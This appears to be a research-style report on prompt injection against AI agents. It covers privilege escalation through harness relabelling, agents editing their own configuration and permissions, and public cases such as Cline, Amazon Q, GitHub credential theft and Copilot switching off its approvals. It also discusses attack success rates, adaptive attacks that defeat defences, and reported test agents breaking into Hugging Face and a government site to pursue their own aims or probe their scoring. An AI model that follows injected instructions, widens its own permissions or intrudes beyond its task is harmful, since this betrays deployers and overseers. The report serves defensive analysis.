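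### Text that gains rank inside the harness

When one agent passes work to another, injected text may gain authority over the model as well as access to more tools. It gains authority if the harness presents text from an outside file to the second agent as a user's request, which ranks above tool output.

*When Context Gets Root*, from August 2026, measured the effect in six harnesses for coding agents. The attacker controlled only files in the project the agent was working on and had 13 goals, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and gaining remote control of the computer. With older injection methods, in which the text kept its low rank, most attempts failed. The attacker achieved at most 7 goals, in Google's Gemini CLI, and none in two widely used harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When the text gained the rank of a user's request, the attacker achieved all 13 goals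 in all six harnesses.

The researchers counted a goal as achieved if one attempt in ten succeeded, so the perfect score overstates how reliable the attack was. Success per attempt ranged from 32 per cent in Claude Code to 100 per cent in Codex. A lower rate may only delay an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Three of the harnesses also offer an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks each action before the harness runs it. With the reviewer switched on, the older methods achieved none of the 13 goals, but the attacks that raised the text's rank again achieved all of them. In one case, the reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but allowed it because the conversation falsely appeared to show that the user had approved it. Better risk assessment would not necessarily have prevented this, since the reviewer's mistake was about who had asked for the action.

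The agents kept the same credentials throughout, but the injected text gained influence over the model and, through the reviewer, over which actions the harness allowed. The experiments used coding agents, so the success rates may not carry over to a service desk. But any harness that relabels a ticket's text as it passes between agents could have the same weakness. A single-agent system could have it too, because some harnesses also raised the rank of text when they stored it as a goal or scheduled task and later returned it to the model.

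### Agents that can change their own settings

An agent's settings include its standing instructions, the tools it may use and the actions that need approval. If the agent can edit these settings, one successful injection can cause a lasting change. In further experiments in *When Context Gets Root*, the attacker's text ended up in the agent's own configuration, which the harness loaded again in later sessions with roughly the authority of a system prompt. The attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and setup when the altered configuration openly described the harmful behaviour, and in every combination when the configuration concealed it. None of the 55 involved Claude Code.

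An agent can also add to its own permissions. The service-desk agent can change group membership, so it might add its own service account to the payments group. A would then exceed 40, and the next ticket would reach an agent with more permissions. A count of 40 can be far too low, because if one of those permissions lets the agent change any group, an attacker can eventually gain whatever any group in the organisation provides.

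Permissions that control other permissions therefore need their own category. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, already separates "permissions management" from ordinary write actions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest counting 1 unit for an agent's permission to read, 3 for permission to write and 9 for permission to administer, meaning to change settings or decide who may do what. They offer these weights as an illustration and have not tested them.

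### Whether privilege has escalated

One objection to calling all this privilege escalation is that every call may have been within the agent's permissions. The agent had a valid token, the payment system checked it, and the access controls worked as designed, so the broker did not break into the system. On this view, the broker misused an existing privilege without anyone gaining a new one.

The agent gained no permissions, as the objection says, but the broker gained the use of one. Before the attack, the broker could email the insurer, and afterwards the broker could decide who belonged to the payments group. Privilege escalation means gaining the use of permissions one was not granted, so it depends on what the attacker could do before and after the attack. Tymshare's compiler likewise gained no permissions in the accident, but its customer gained the use of one. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026),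 a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is compatible with this reading. It defines the attacker's aim as gaining "higher-level permissions" and lists permission to perform one specific function among its examples.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the agent's actions with its task, and defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. An action outside set T is therefore an escalation even if it is inside set A. This definition lets a defender look for actions that don't fit the task without having to identify the attacker. It also covers the values in each call, so moving the wrong employee counts as an escalation even though the task involves moving someone.

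This definition has two problems. The minimum a task needs is often unknown in advance, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Taken literally, the definition also excludes an employee who asks for everyone's salary, because that request requires looking up the salaries. Ji and colleagues do count malicious users among the possible attackers, and one of their tests involves a house guest who may leave messages but uses the home's agent to open the front door. The natural explanation of the violation is that guests were not allowed to open the door, whatever task the agent was performing.

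The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a related term, "privilege compromise", for when an agent gains more access than its function requires, including through misconfiguration. An agent can have this excess access for years without anyone attacking it. It is clearer to call the unneeded access "excess permission" and reserve "privilege escalation" for cases where someone uses the agent to do what they otherwise could not.

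Under this definition, a technician who is allowed to reset passwords does not escalate privilege by planting an instruction that makes the agent reset one, although the log will show the agent's name instead of the technician's. A broker who gets the same reset by lying about a manager's approval does escalate privilege, even without giving the agent any instruction. The broker's case counts because the term describes what the attacker gained, whether through prompt injection, false information or a software bug.

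An attack can succeed without any single call looking wrong. In Costello's test, an administrator's agents were allowed to read the confidential ticket and edit the attacker's ticket, and the leak came from doing one after the other. Chu identifies this as a general feature of attacks on agents, where authorised actions can combine to cause harm. A system that checks each call only against the agent's permissions would approve all of these actions.

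In all these cases, an outsider directs the agent. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to pursue their own aims. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how their test was scored.

### Whether jailbreaking is privilege escalation

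In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use "privilege escalation" in yet another way, to mean jailbreaking. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and divide its attacks into seven stages. The injection itself is the first stage, "initial access", and privilege escalation is the second. Later stages include gathering information, persisting in the agent's memory, spreading to other systems and finally doing the harm.

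Brodt and colleagues recognise that this is an unusual meaning. They say that a language model has no conventional user accounts or root access (full control of a computer). They use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to do things that it can do but that its training or system prompt prohibits. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* similarly lists privilege escalation as one purpose of jailbreaking when the attacker uses it to invoke tools.

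Calling a jailbreak privilege escalation makes sense when only the model's refusal stops an attacker from using a tool. Suppose the insurer lets its agent edit any group and relies on the system prompt to keep it away from the payments group. A jailbreak that overcomes this rule lets the attacker use a permission they were never granted, which is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear, one of Brodt and colleagues' examples, doesn't give the attacker access to anything.

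For a service desk, the larger problem is that the kill chain can put privilege escalation at the wrong stage. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, and that injection alone may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway. The service-desk agent resets passwords and changes groups all day. An outsider who gets it to do either gains use of the desk's permissions at the stage called initial access, without a jailbreak. A deployer who read the chain as a list of barriers might therefore spend money on making the model harder to jailbreak and leave the agent with all 40 permissions.

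## Public cases in which agents changed systems for an attacker

The published cases closest to the service-desk agent involve coding agents, which read bug reports and code changes submitted by strangers and can often run commands. The evidence comes in three grades. In an exploited case, someone carried out the attack against people who had not agreed to a test. In a demonstrated case, a researcher made the attack work on a product in general use. A tested attack has worked only in an experiment, such as the refund dispute in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. All the cases in the table are exploited or demonstrated, though three need a qualification.

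| Case | What the agent read | What the agent held | What happened or could have | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Issues that any GitHub user could post | A command line on a machine linked to the release process | Someone published an altered package | Exploited, but the agent's part is an inference |
| Amazon Q Developer, July 2025 | Instructions an attacker had planted in its software | The developer's own access | AWS shipped the instructions, but they failed to run | Attempted on real users |
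| Three coding agents, April 2026 | Titles, issues and comments on GitHub | A command line, with keys and tokens in reach | The agents published the credentials | Demonstrated |
| GitHub Copilot, August 2025 | Code, web pages, issues and tool results | Permission to edit its own settings | The agent ran commands without approval | Demonstrated |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Incoming email | Read access to a user's documents and messages | Data could leak, but nothing could change | Demonstrated |
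| ServiceNow, January 2026 | Requests from an impostor | The permissions of the person impersonated | An outsider could create an administrator account | Demonstrated, with the fault in authentication |

### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) posted on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one. Each new issue started the agent automatically, and the issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt.

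The sorting agent could read the project's code and write to issues but could not change the code, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). It could also run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. That machine shared a cache, a store of saved files, with the job that released a new version of Cline every night. The nightly job held the credentials for publishing Cline's software, so an attacker who controlled the sorting agent could also gain control of the releases. A review of the agent's GitHub permissions would not have revealed this, much as a review of ServiceNow's categorising agent would not have revealed the agents it could recruit.

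The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. Khan's account, *Clinejection* (2026), lists several more attempts to contact the company over the next five weeks, none of which got a substantive reply. Khan published the finding on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry developers use to install JavaScript packages. The page Cline checked afterwards showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

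Early on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. By then, developers had downloaded the altered package roughly 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

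Cline calls the effect on users low, which is fair because the addition was harmless, but whoever held the token could have added something much worse. The same weakness had also exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extensions, which is why Khan feared an attack on millions of developers. Cline had successfully replaced those tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions of the extensions.

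It is less certain that prompt injection gave this person the token. Cline presents the sorting agent as the way in but does not identify a malicious issue. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, with traces that resembled those of a testing tool he had published. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious route but leaves the question open. The traces do not seem to come from his own tests, because he ran those on a copy of the project. In a statement listed by the AI Incident Database, he also denies any overt testing on Cline. Real users certainly received an altered package, and a hijacked agent probably made that possible.

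Cline judged that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It said that any future automation would be read-only and have no command line, and it did not try to build a version of the agent that resists injection. It also stopped jobs with publishing credentials from using the shared cache, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build.

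### The Amazon Q Developer extension

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds Amazon's coding agent to Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. In July 2025, an outsider planted instructions in the extension's public code, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shipped them to users in version 1.84.0. The instructions told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). A coding agent on a developer's computer can usually delete whatever the developer can.

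AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used this token, rather than prompt injection, to add code containing instructions for an agent to the project. The next release included that code automatically. The Cline attack probably happened in the opposite order, with a hijacked agent leading to a stolen credential. An organisation can therefore lose control of its agent through the system that builds it, even if it restricts what the agent reads.

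A syntax error stopped the planted code from running, and AWS found no changes to its services or to customers' systems. The case is still stronger evidence than a demonstration, because the attacker was real and the code reached real users.

AWS's description of the event changed over two days. On 23 July 2025, AWS wrote that security researchers had reported an attempted code change, and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". On 25 July, it wrote that the extension had been distributed with the malicious code. A customer who read only the first version would have had little reason to look for the code on their computers. AWS now advises everyone to remove version 1.84.0, which still contains the code.

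BeyondMachines, which covers security incidents, called Amazon's initial response opaque. It reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what the attacker called Amazon's "AI security theater". BeyondMachines also blames the incident on a loose process for accepting changes from strangers, while AWS blames the token, and both explanations could be true.

AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. These repairs closed the attacker's route into the project but did not change how the agent would treat a malicious instruction in a file. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) described flaws in how the same product handled such instructions, which let the agent run certain commands without asking the developer. Two updates in July 2025 made it ask first.

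### Three coding agents on GitHub

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published one attack pattern that worked on agents from three vendors. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security problems; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot agent, which works on issues people assign to it. All three run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs in response to events in a project.

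Each agent read text that an outsider could write, such as the title of a proposed change or a comment on an issue, and could run commands in an environment that held the project's keys and access tokens. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reports that injected text got all three agents to find these credentials and publish them on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the research on the Google and GitHub agents. The Anthropic and Google agents could start without any action by the project's owners. Someone had to assign the issue to GitHub's Copilot, but that person could not see the instructions on the page.

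The agents themselves only posted a comment or added a file. The stolen tokens were the greater danger. If a project's token allowed changes to its code, an outsider with the token could make those changes without the agent.

GitHub had given Copilot three extra protections, which filtered the secrets that commands could see, scanned outgoing work for credentials and limited network connections. Guan got past all three. The network limit could not have stopped this attack, because the agent has to send its work to GitHub, and the credentials left by the same route.

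All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid rewards, but they disagreed with Guan about what needed fixing. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and that its documentation tells users to run the tool only on changes they trust. Anthropic then blocked one command. Guan thinks that a reviewing agent should have only the tools it needs for reviewing, and that blocking commands one by one leaves others that do the same job.

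Google added protective wording to its agent's system prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek, in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that this did not change the agent's tools. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan showed that GitHub's software was meant to prevent this leak, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation".

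Anthropic's position is reasonable for a project that accepts changes only from its own staff, but open-source projects exist partly to receive changes from strangers. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project. Guan says some projects override this default but doesn't estimate how many, and nobody has published a count of the projects at risk.

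Lyons and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* both report that none of the vendors issued a public advisory or an entry in the CVE catalogue, which numbers known software flaws. Some projects pin their tools to a fixed version, and Guan knows of users who still run a vulnerable one.

Others had found the same pattern. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts that Rein Daelman of Aikido Security got Google's agent to leak credentials from Google's own project, and that Google fixed the problem within four days. Microsoft later found that another of Anthropic's GitHub tools could expose secrets. Aikido published its work in December 2025, the same month Cline switched on its sorting agent, and Khan points out that the work described the mistake Cline had made.

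### The Copilot settings flaw

The flaw CVE-2025-53773 let GitHub Copilot remove its own restrictions when it worked as an agent in Visual Studio Code. Copilot could edit files in the developer's project without asking, including one with a setting that turned off all requests for approval. Text injected into code, a web page or an issue could get the agent to change that setting and then run commands on the developer's computer.

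Johann Rehberger reported this flaw to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft fixed it that August, and Rehberger then described it in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. He showed the attack on Windows and macOS, and connected a test computer to a server that could control it remotely. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk also found the flaw.

Copilot could edit a file that controlled its own permissions, so its seemingly ordinary write access was closer to what Parkinson and colleagues call permission to administer. The flaw was one of a series that Rehberger published that month, and Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that at least one other also involved an agent editing a configuration file.

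The official entry, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The US cyber security agency, CISA, marked its exploitation as "none" on 13 August 2025, one day after the entry appeared, so that assessment does not rule out later attacks on people who were slow to update. The entry lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger's demonstration used Visual Studio Code, which is a different program. A company that searched the catalogue for Visual Studio Code could easily have missed the flaw.

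The first fix may also have been incomplete. In November 2025, Marzuk wrote in a post collected by Intruder that he had bypassed it and that Microsoft had since released another fix under a new CVE number. Rehberger would prefer that a person approve every edit before the agent makes it. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot with several models and, The Stack reports, found that even the most resistant could be tricked reliably. He also concluded that users still had to watch what the agent did.

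### Two flaws that only look similar

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection that let an attacker steal data but not change it. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's email and documents. The research group Aim Labs showed in June 2025 that an outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak other data to the outsider without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Such a leak can cause severe and irreversible harm, but it leaves the organisation with no altered accounts, records or settings to find and restore.

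ServiceNow's CVE-2025-12420 gave an attacker write access without prompt injection. AppOmni's Aaron Costello, who also demonstrated the Now Assist attack, published the flaw in January 2026, after ServiceNow had fixed it. A faulty identity check let an outsider who knew a user's email address pose as that user. By posing as an administrator, Costello could get an AI agent to create a new administrator account. A model that ignored all injected text would have done the same, because the request appeared to come from an administrator. The agent made the flaw more useful to an attacker, but the fix belonged in the identity check.

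### Cases since July 2026

Recent incidents provide more evidence about what attackers try to make agents read than about what agents have changed. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four new demonstrations from separate research teams in about ten days of July. In August, Rehberger reported an attack that got Claude Code to run malicious code, but this was also a demonstration.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December, a developer's agent was making ordinary requests to Alibaba Cloud when some of the error replies contained instructions for the agent. It was told to send the computer's login name, the address of the project's code, and the instructions and tools it had been given, but not to change anything. The developer sent nothing, and there is no sign that any other agent did.

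Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them, but the developer got the same reply to a single request. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer's checks suggested that the replies came from Alibaba Cloud's servers. The case is awkward for deployers because the connection was genuine and the developer had chosen the provider, but the provider had no authority to question his agent about its work.

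### Public bodies

No published case shows an outsider using injected text to hijack an agent run by a public body. Several incidents in 2026 involved both AI and a government system, but where the details are known, the agents came from outside the government body.

The most serious case was in Australia. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find figures on the country's spending on medicines. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that on 18 June the agent broke into a government statistics service and gained the ability to write files to its server. *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had reached non-public files but no personal information. Neither account mentions an injected instruction. No outsider had tricked the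 agent, and the government had not deployed it.

*AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) describes agents that apparently tried to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada while looking for public data.

Less is known about the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, like the agency in the service-desk example. The department took its online services down in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the incident "an AI-enabled attack" but did not say what it involved or whether the AI had acted alone (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Nothing published suggests that the attackers hijacked one of the department's own agents.

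The lack of a public-sector case is weak evidence that public bodies are safe. Judging by NASCIO's survey and the federal inventories, few of them seem to run agents that could be hijacked, so there might be no cases even if every agent were easy to hijack.

Researchers also tend to work where they can test freely. Khan could copy Cline's project and attack the copy, but outside researchers can't copy a benefits agency's systems, and planting instructions in its real ticket queue could be a crime. An agency might also miss a successful attack, since its logs would show the changes as the agent's normal work. Public bodies that used an affected version of Copilot had the same flaw as companies that used it.

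The lack of public reports suggests that attackers are not yet using public agents to delete records or redirect payments on a large scale, because claimants would notice and some cases would probably have become public. But a single wrongly reset password could easily stay hidden.

### Use by criminals

Figures on criminal use are hard to interpret. In a report published in July 2026, the security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May, to nearly 1 per cent of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. The figure counts suspicious text that arrived, so it does not show how often an agent obeyed or what the agent could have changed. Some of the rise may come from better detection, or from companies testing their own agents. Check Point also sees only some of the world's prompts, and its customers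 may be unusual. Still, the rise was too fast to come only from demonstrations by a few researchers.

Check Point also says that AI "now does the hands-on work inside live intrusions". That describes criminals who run their own agents, which is a separate problem from hijacking someone else's.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. SmarterArticles reports that attackers have begun to plant configuration files that agents load again in later sessions, so a single successful attack lasts longer.

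404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* describes a related attack, in which hackers planted malware in Microsoft projects on GitHub to steal credentials from people who opened the code in tools such as Claude Code. Microsoft then shut down more than 70 of its projects on the site. Opening the code may have been enough to trigger the malware. If so, the agent did not have to follow any instruction, and the attack was closer to ordinary malware aimed at people who use agents.

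### What the cases share

In the attacks on coding agents, attackers could reach more than the agents' listed permissions suggested. Cline's sorting agent could not change code, but it shared a cache with a job that could publish code. Guan's agents were meant to review code or fix small problems, but the project's keys were on the same machine. Copilot could at first only edit files, but one of those files controlled its approvals, so editing it let Copilot do more. To work out what an agent can do, an administrator has to consider the credentials on the same machine, the files that other programs will later rely on and the agent's own settings.

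Outsiders found most of these weaknesses, and they often struggled to get a response. Khan waited more than five weeks, and GitHub initially closed Guan's report. The company running the agent rarely seems to have noticed the problem first, which suggests that other cases have gone unreported. The defences did little to limit the damage in the two cases that reached real users. The attacker's code at Amazon contained an error, and the intruder at Cline chose to install a harmless program.

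Most of the lasting repairs restricted what the agent could do or reach. Cline removed its agent's access to the command line, and Amazon made its agent ask before running certain commands. Google added wording, and Anthropic blocked a single command. These two changes were easier to introduce, but they left each agent able to do most of what it could before, and Guan expects variants of the attack to work.

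Like these coding agents, the service-desk agent starts work automatically on text that strangers can send. But it has no command line, which would let an attacker do almost anything the machine allows, so the attacker would have to start with the resets, group changes and record edits it can perform.

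## How often injections succeed

The public cases show that outsiders can take over agents, but not how often they try and fail. A failed injection may leave only an odd ticket at a service desk, and deployers rarely count those. In a test, researchers know how many attacks they made, so they can calculate a success rate.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. If 3 of 100 malicious tickets get the service-desk agent to reset a password, the rate is 3 per cent. The rate depends on the attacker's goal and knowledge, the number of tries, the harness and the definition of success. Published rates for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, range from 0 to 10 per cent.

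### What counts as a success

Suppose a tester sends the service-desk agent 100 tickets, each meant to get an outsider's account into the payments group. In 30 cases the agent writes that it will make the change, in 12 it calls the tool, and in 4 the staff directory accepts the call. The success rate could be 30, 12 or 4 per cent, depending on what counts as success. The insurer would care most about the 4 per cent figure, but someone comparing models would want the 12 per cent figure, because the directory's access controls, not the model, stopped eight of those calls.

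Some tests check only the text a model produces. StruQ, a paper that introduces a training method of the same name, measured whether an attacker could make the model produce a fixed phrase. Printing the phrase doesn't change anything in a company's or government's systems, and a model that prints it might still refuse to move money.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, counted completed actions. They built simulated versions of an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They paired 97 ordinary tasks with various attacker goals to make 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a program inspects the simulated systems after each run to check, for example, whether an email was sent or money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a second language model as the judge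 because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Their attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases against the best agents, and in 8 per cent when a separate program screened for injections. Attacks rarely worked when the attacker's goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often followed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task, which counted as a failed attack. In 2024 even the best models solved fewer than 66 per cent of the ordinary tasks with no attacker present, so some of the low attack success rates were due to limited ability. Today's models are much more capable, so deployers can't rely on them to fail at the attacker's task.

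### Attacks made for the target

AgentDojo's first attacks used much the same wording for every model, but a real attacker can study one system and tailor an attack to it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, measured how much difference this makes. It came from the US government's centre for testing AI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the centre CAISI that summer, MeriTalk reports.

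CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models of its day. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, and the success rate rose to 81 per cent. The attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, so an outsider might not need to know much about the organisation.

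An adaptive attack is a test attack tailored to a specific defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, some meant for jailbreaks and some for prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

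Two of the defences change only the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks beat them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks found by an automated search for better wording beat both more than 95 per cent of the time. The search raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2 to 96 per cent. Of four programs that detect injections, three failed more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time.

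Attackers also did better when they knew about the defence. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know it was there and 95 per cent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so keeping it secret would have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks.

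Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need, so they set no tight limit on computing power. Their automated search also received the detectors' confidence scores after each attempt. Someone emailing tickets to an insurer would get a reply at best, so the 95 per cent success rate overstates the chance that a stranger's first ticket would work. However, participants in a public contest had less help than the search and did better. Collectively, they broke every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

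### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can usually send another ticket. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. It takes about 300 tries to reach 95 per cent. An attack that nearly always fails can therefore become likely to work at least once within a few months at a busy service desk, if nobody notices the failures.

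Real tries aren't independent. A model that rejects a ticket will probably reject an identical one, especially at temperature zero, a setting at which its output barely varies between runs. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack always works on one kind of ticket in a hundred and never works on the others. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker limited to one of the other 99 kinds will never succeed. After 100 tries on each kind, the attack will still have worked on only 1 per cent of the kinds, compared with about 63 per cent if each try had an independent 1 per cent chance.

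CAISI's results show this effect. It tested five attacker goals, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and found an average success rate of 57 per cent on a single try. After 25 tries at each goal, the average was 80 per cent. If every try had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, two tries would have been enough to pass 80 per cent. Some goals were much harder than others, and the extra tries helped less with those.

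Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing how the company tested the model, gives attack success rates for up to 200 tries. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model as it operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first try and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. If each try had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, eight tries would have been enough to reach about the same rate. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-try rate to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. The software around the model and the kind of work it was doing therefore mattered more than the number of tries.

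The formula for independent tries gives too high an answer for these repeated attacks. It can also give too low an answer, because an attacker who changes the ticket after each refusal may have a better chance on later tries than on the first. However, a deployer who notices a run of strange tickets can block the sender. The 63 per cent figure is a useful warning about repetition, but a poor forecast for any particular service desk.

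Repeated attempts also explain how one contest can produce two very different success rates. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a public competition, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants broke all 50 agents from 10 laboratories. The success rate was 100 per cent when counted by agent, but 4 per cent when counted by conversation. The first rate is more relevant to a deployer who expects a persistent attacker, and the second to one who expects only the occasional hostile email.

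### Current models

Another Gray Swan competition tested indirect injection on 13 models from nine developers. Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. Every model was hijacked at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and that more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was seldom true.

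*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes two competition rules that affect how to read the results. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the success rate per submission would be higher than the rate per try. The organisers also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fair, so some models may behave differently in ordinary use.

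Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, with scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as deleted data or unintended payments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, describes a newer three-week contest with large prizes for injections that work against agents' production harnesses. Such a contest is more relevant to deployers than a test of the model alone.

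Developers' own figures have improved. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, reports that attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 tries on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The rates for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6 and 2.8 per cent. It's hard to say how often attackers would succeed with more tries. Opus 5's rate would rise to about 74 per cent after 1,000 tries if all the scenarios were equally difficult and the tries independent, but it would stay at 2 per cent if 2 per cent of the scenarios were easy and the rest impossible.

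OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also reports that the model had a low failure rate when attacks arrived directly in the chat and a higher one when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent at a service desk faces attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares the newest generation of models in tests run outside the AI laboratories. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. The attackers' goals include stealing data, deploying ransomware and making unauthorised changes to systems, and a program checks whether each attack worked. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort. The margins in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

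| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, protective software on | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same scenarios, protective software off | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
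| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 2.4% ± 2.2 |

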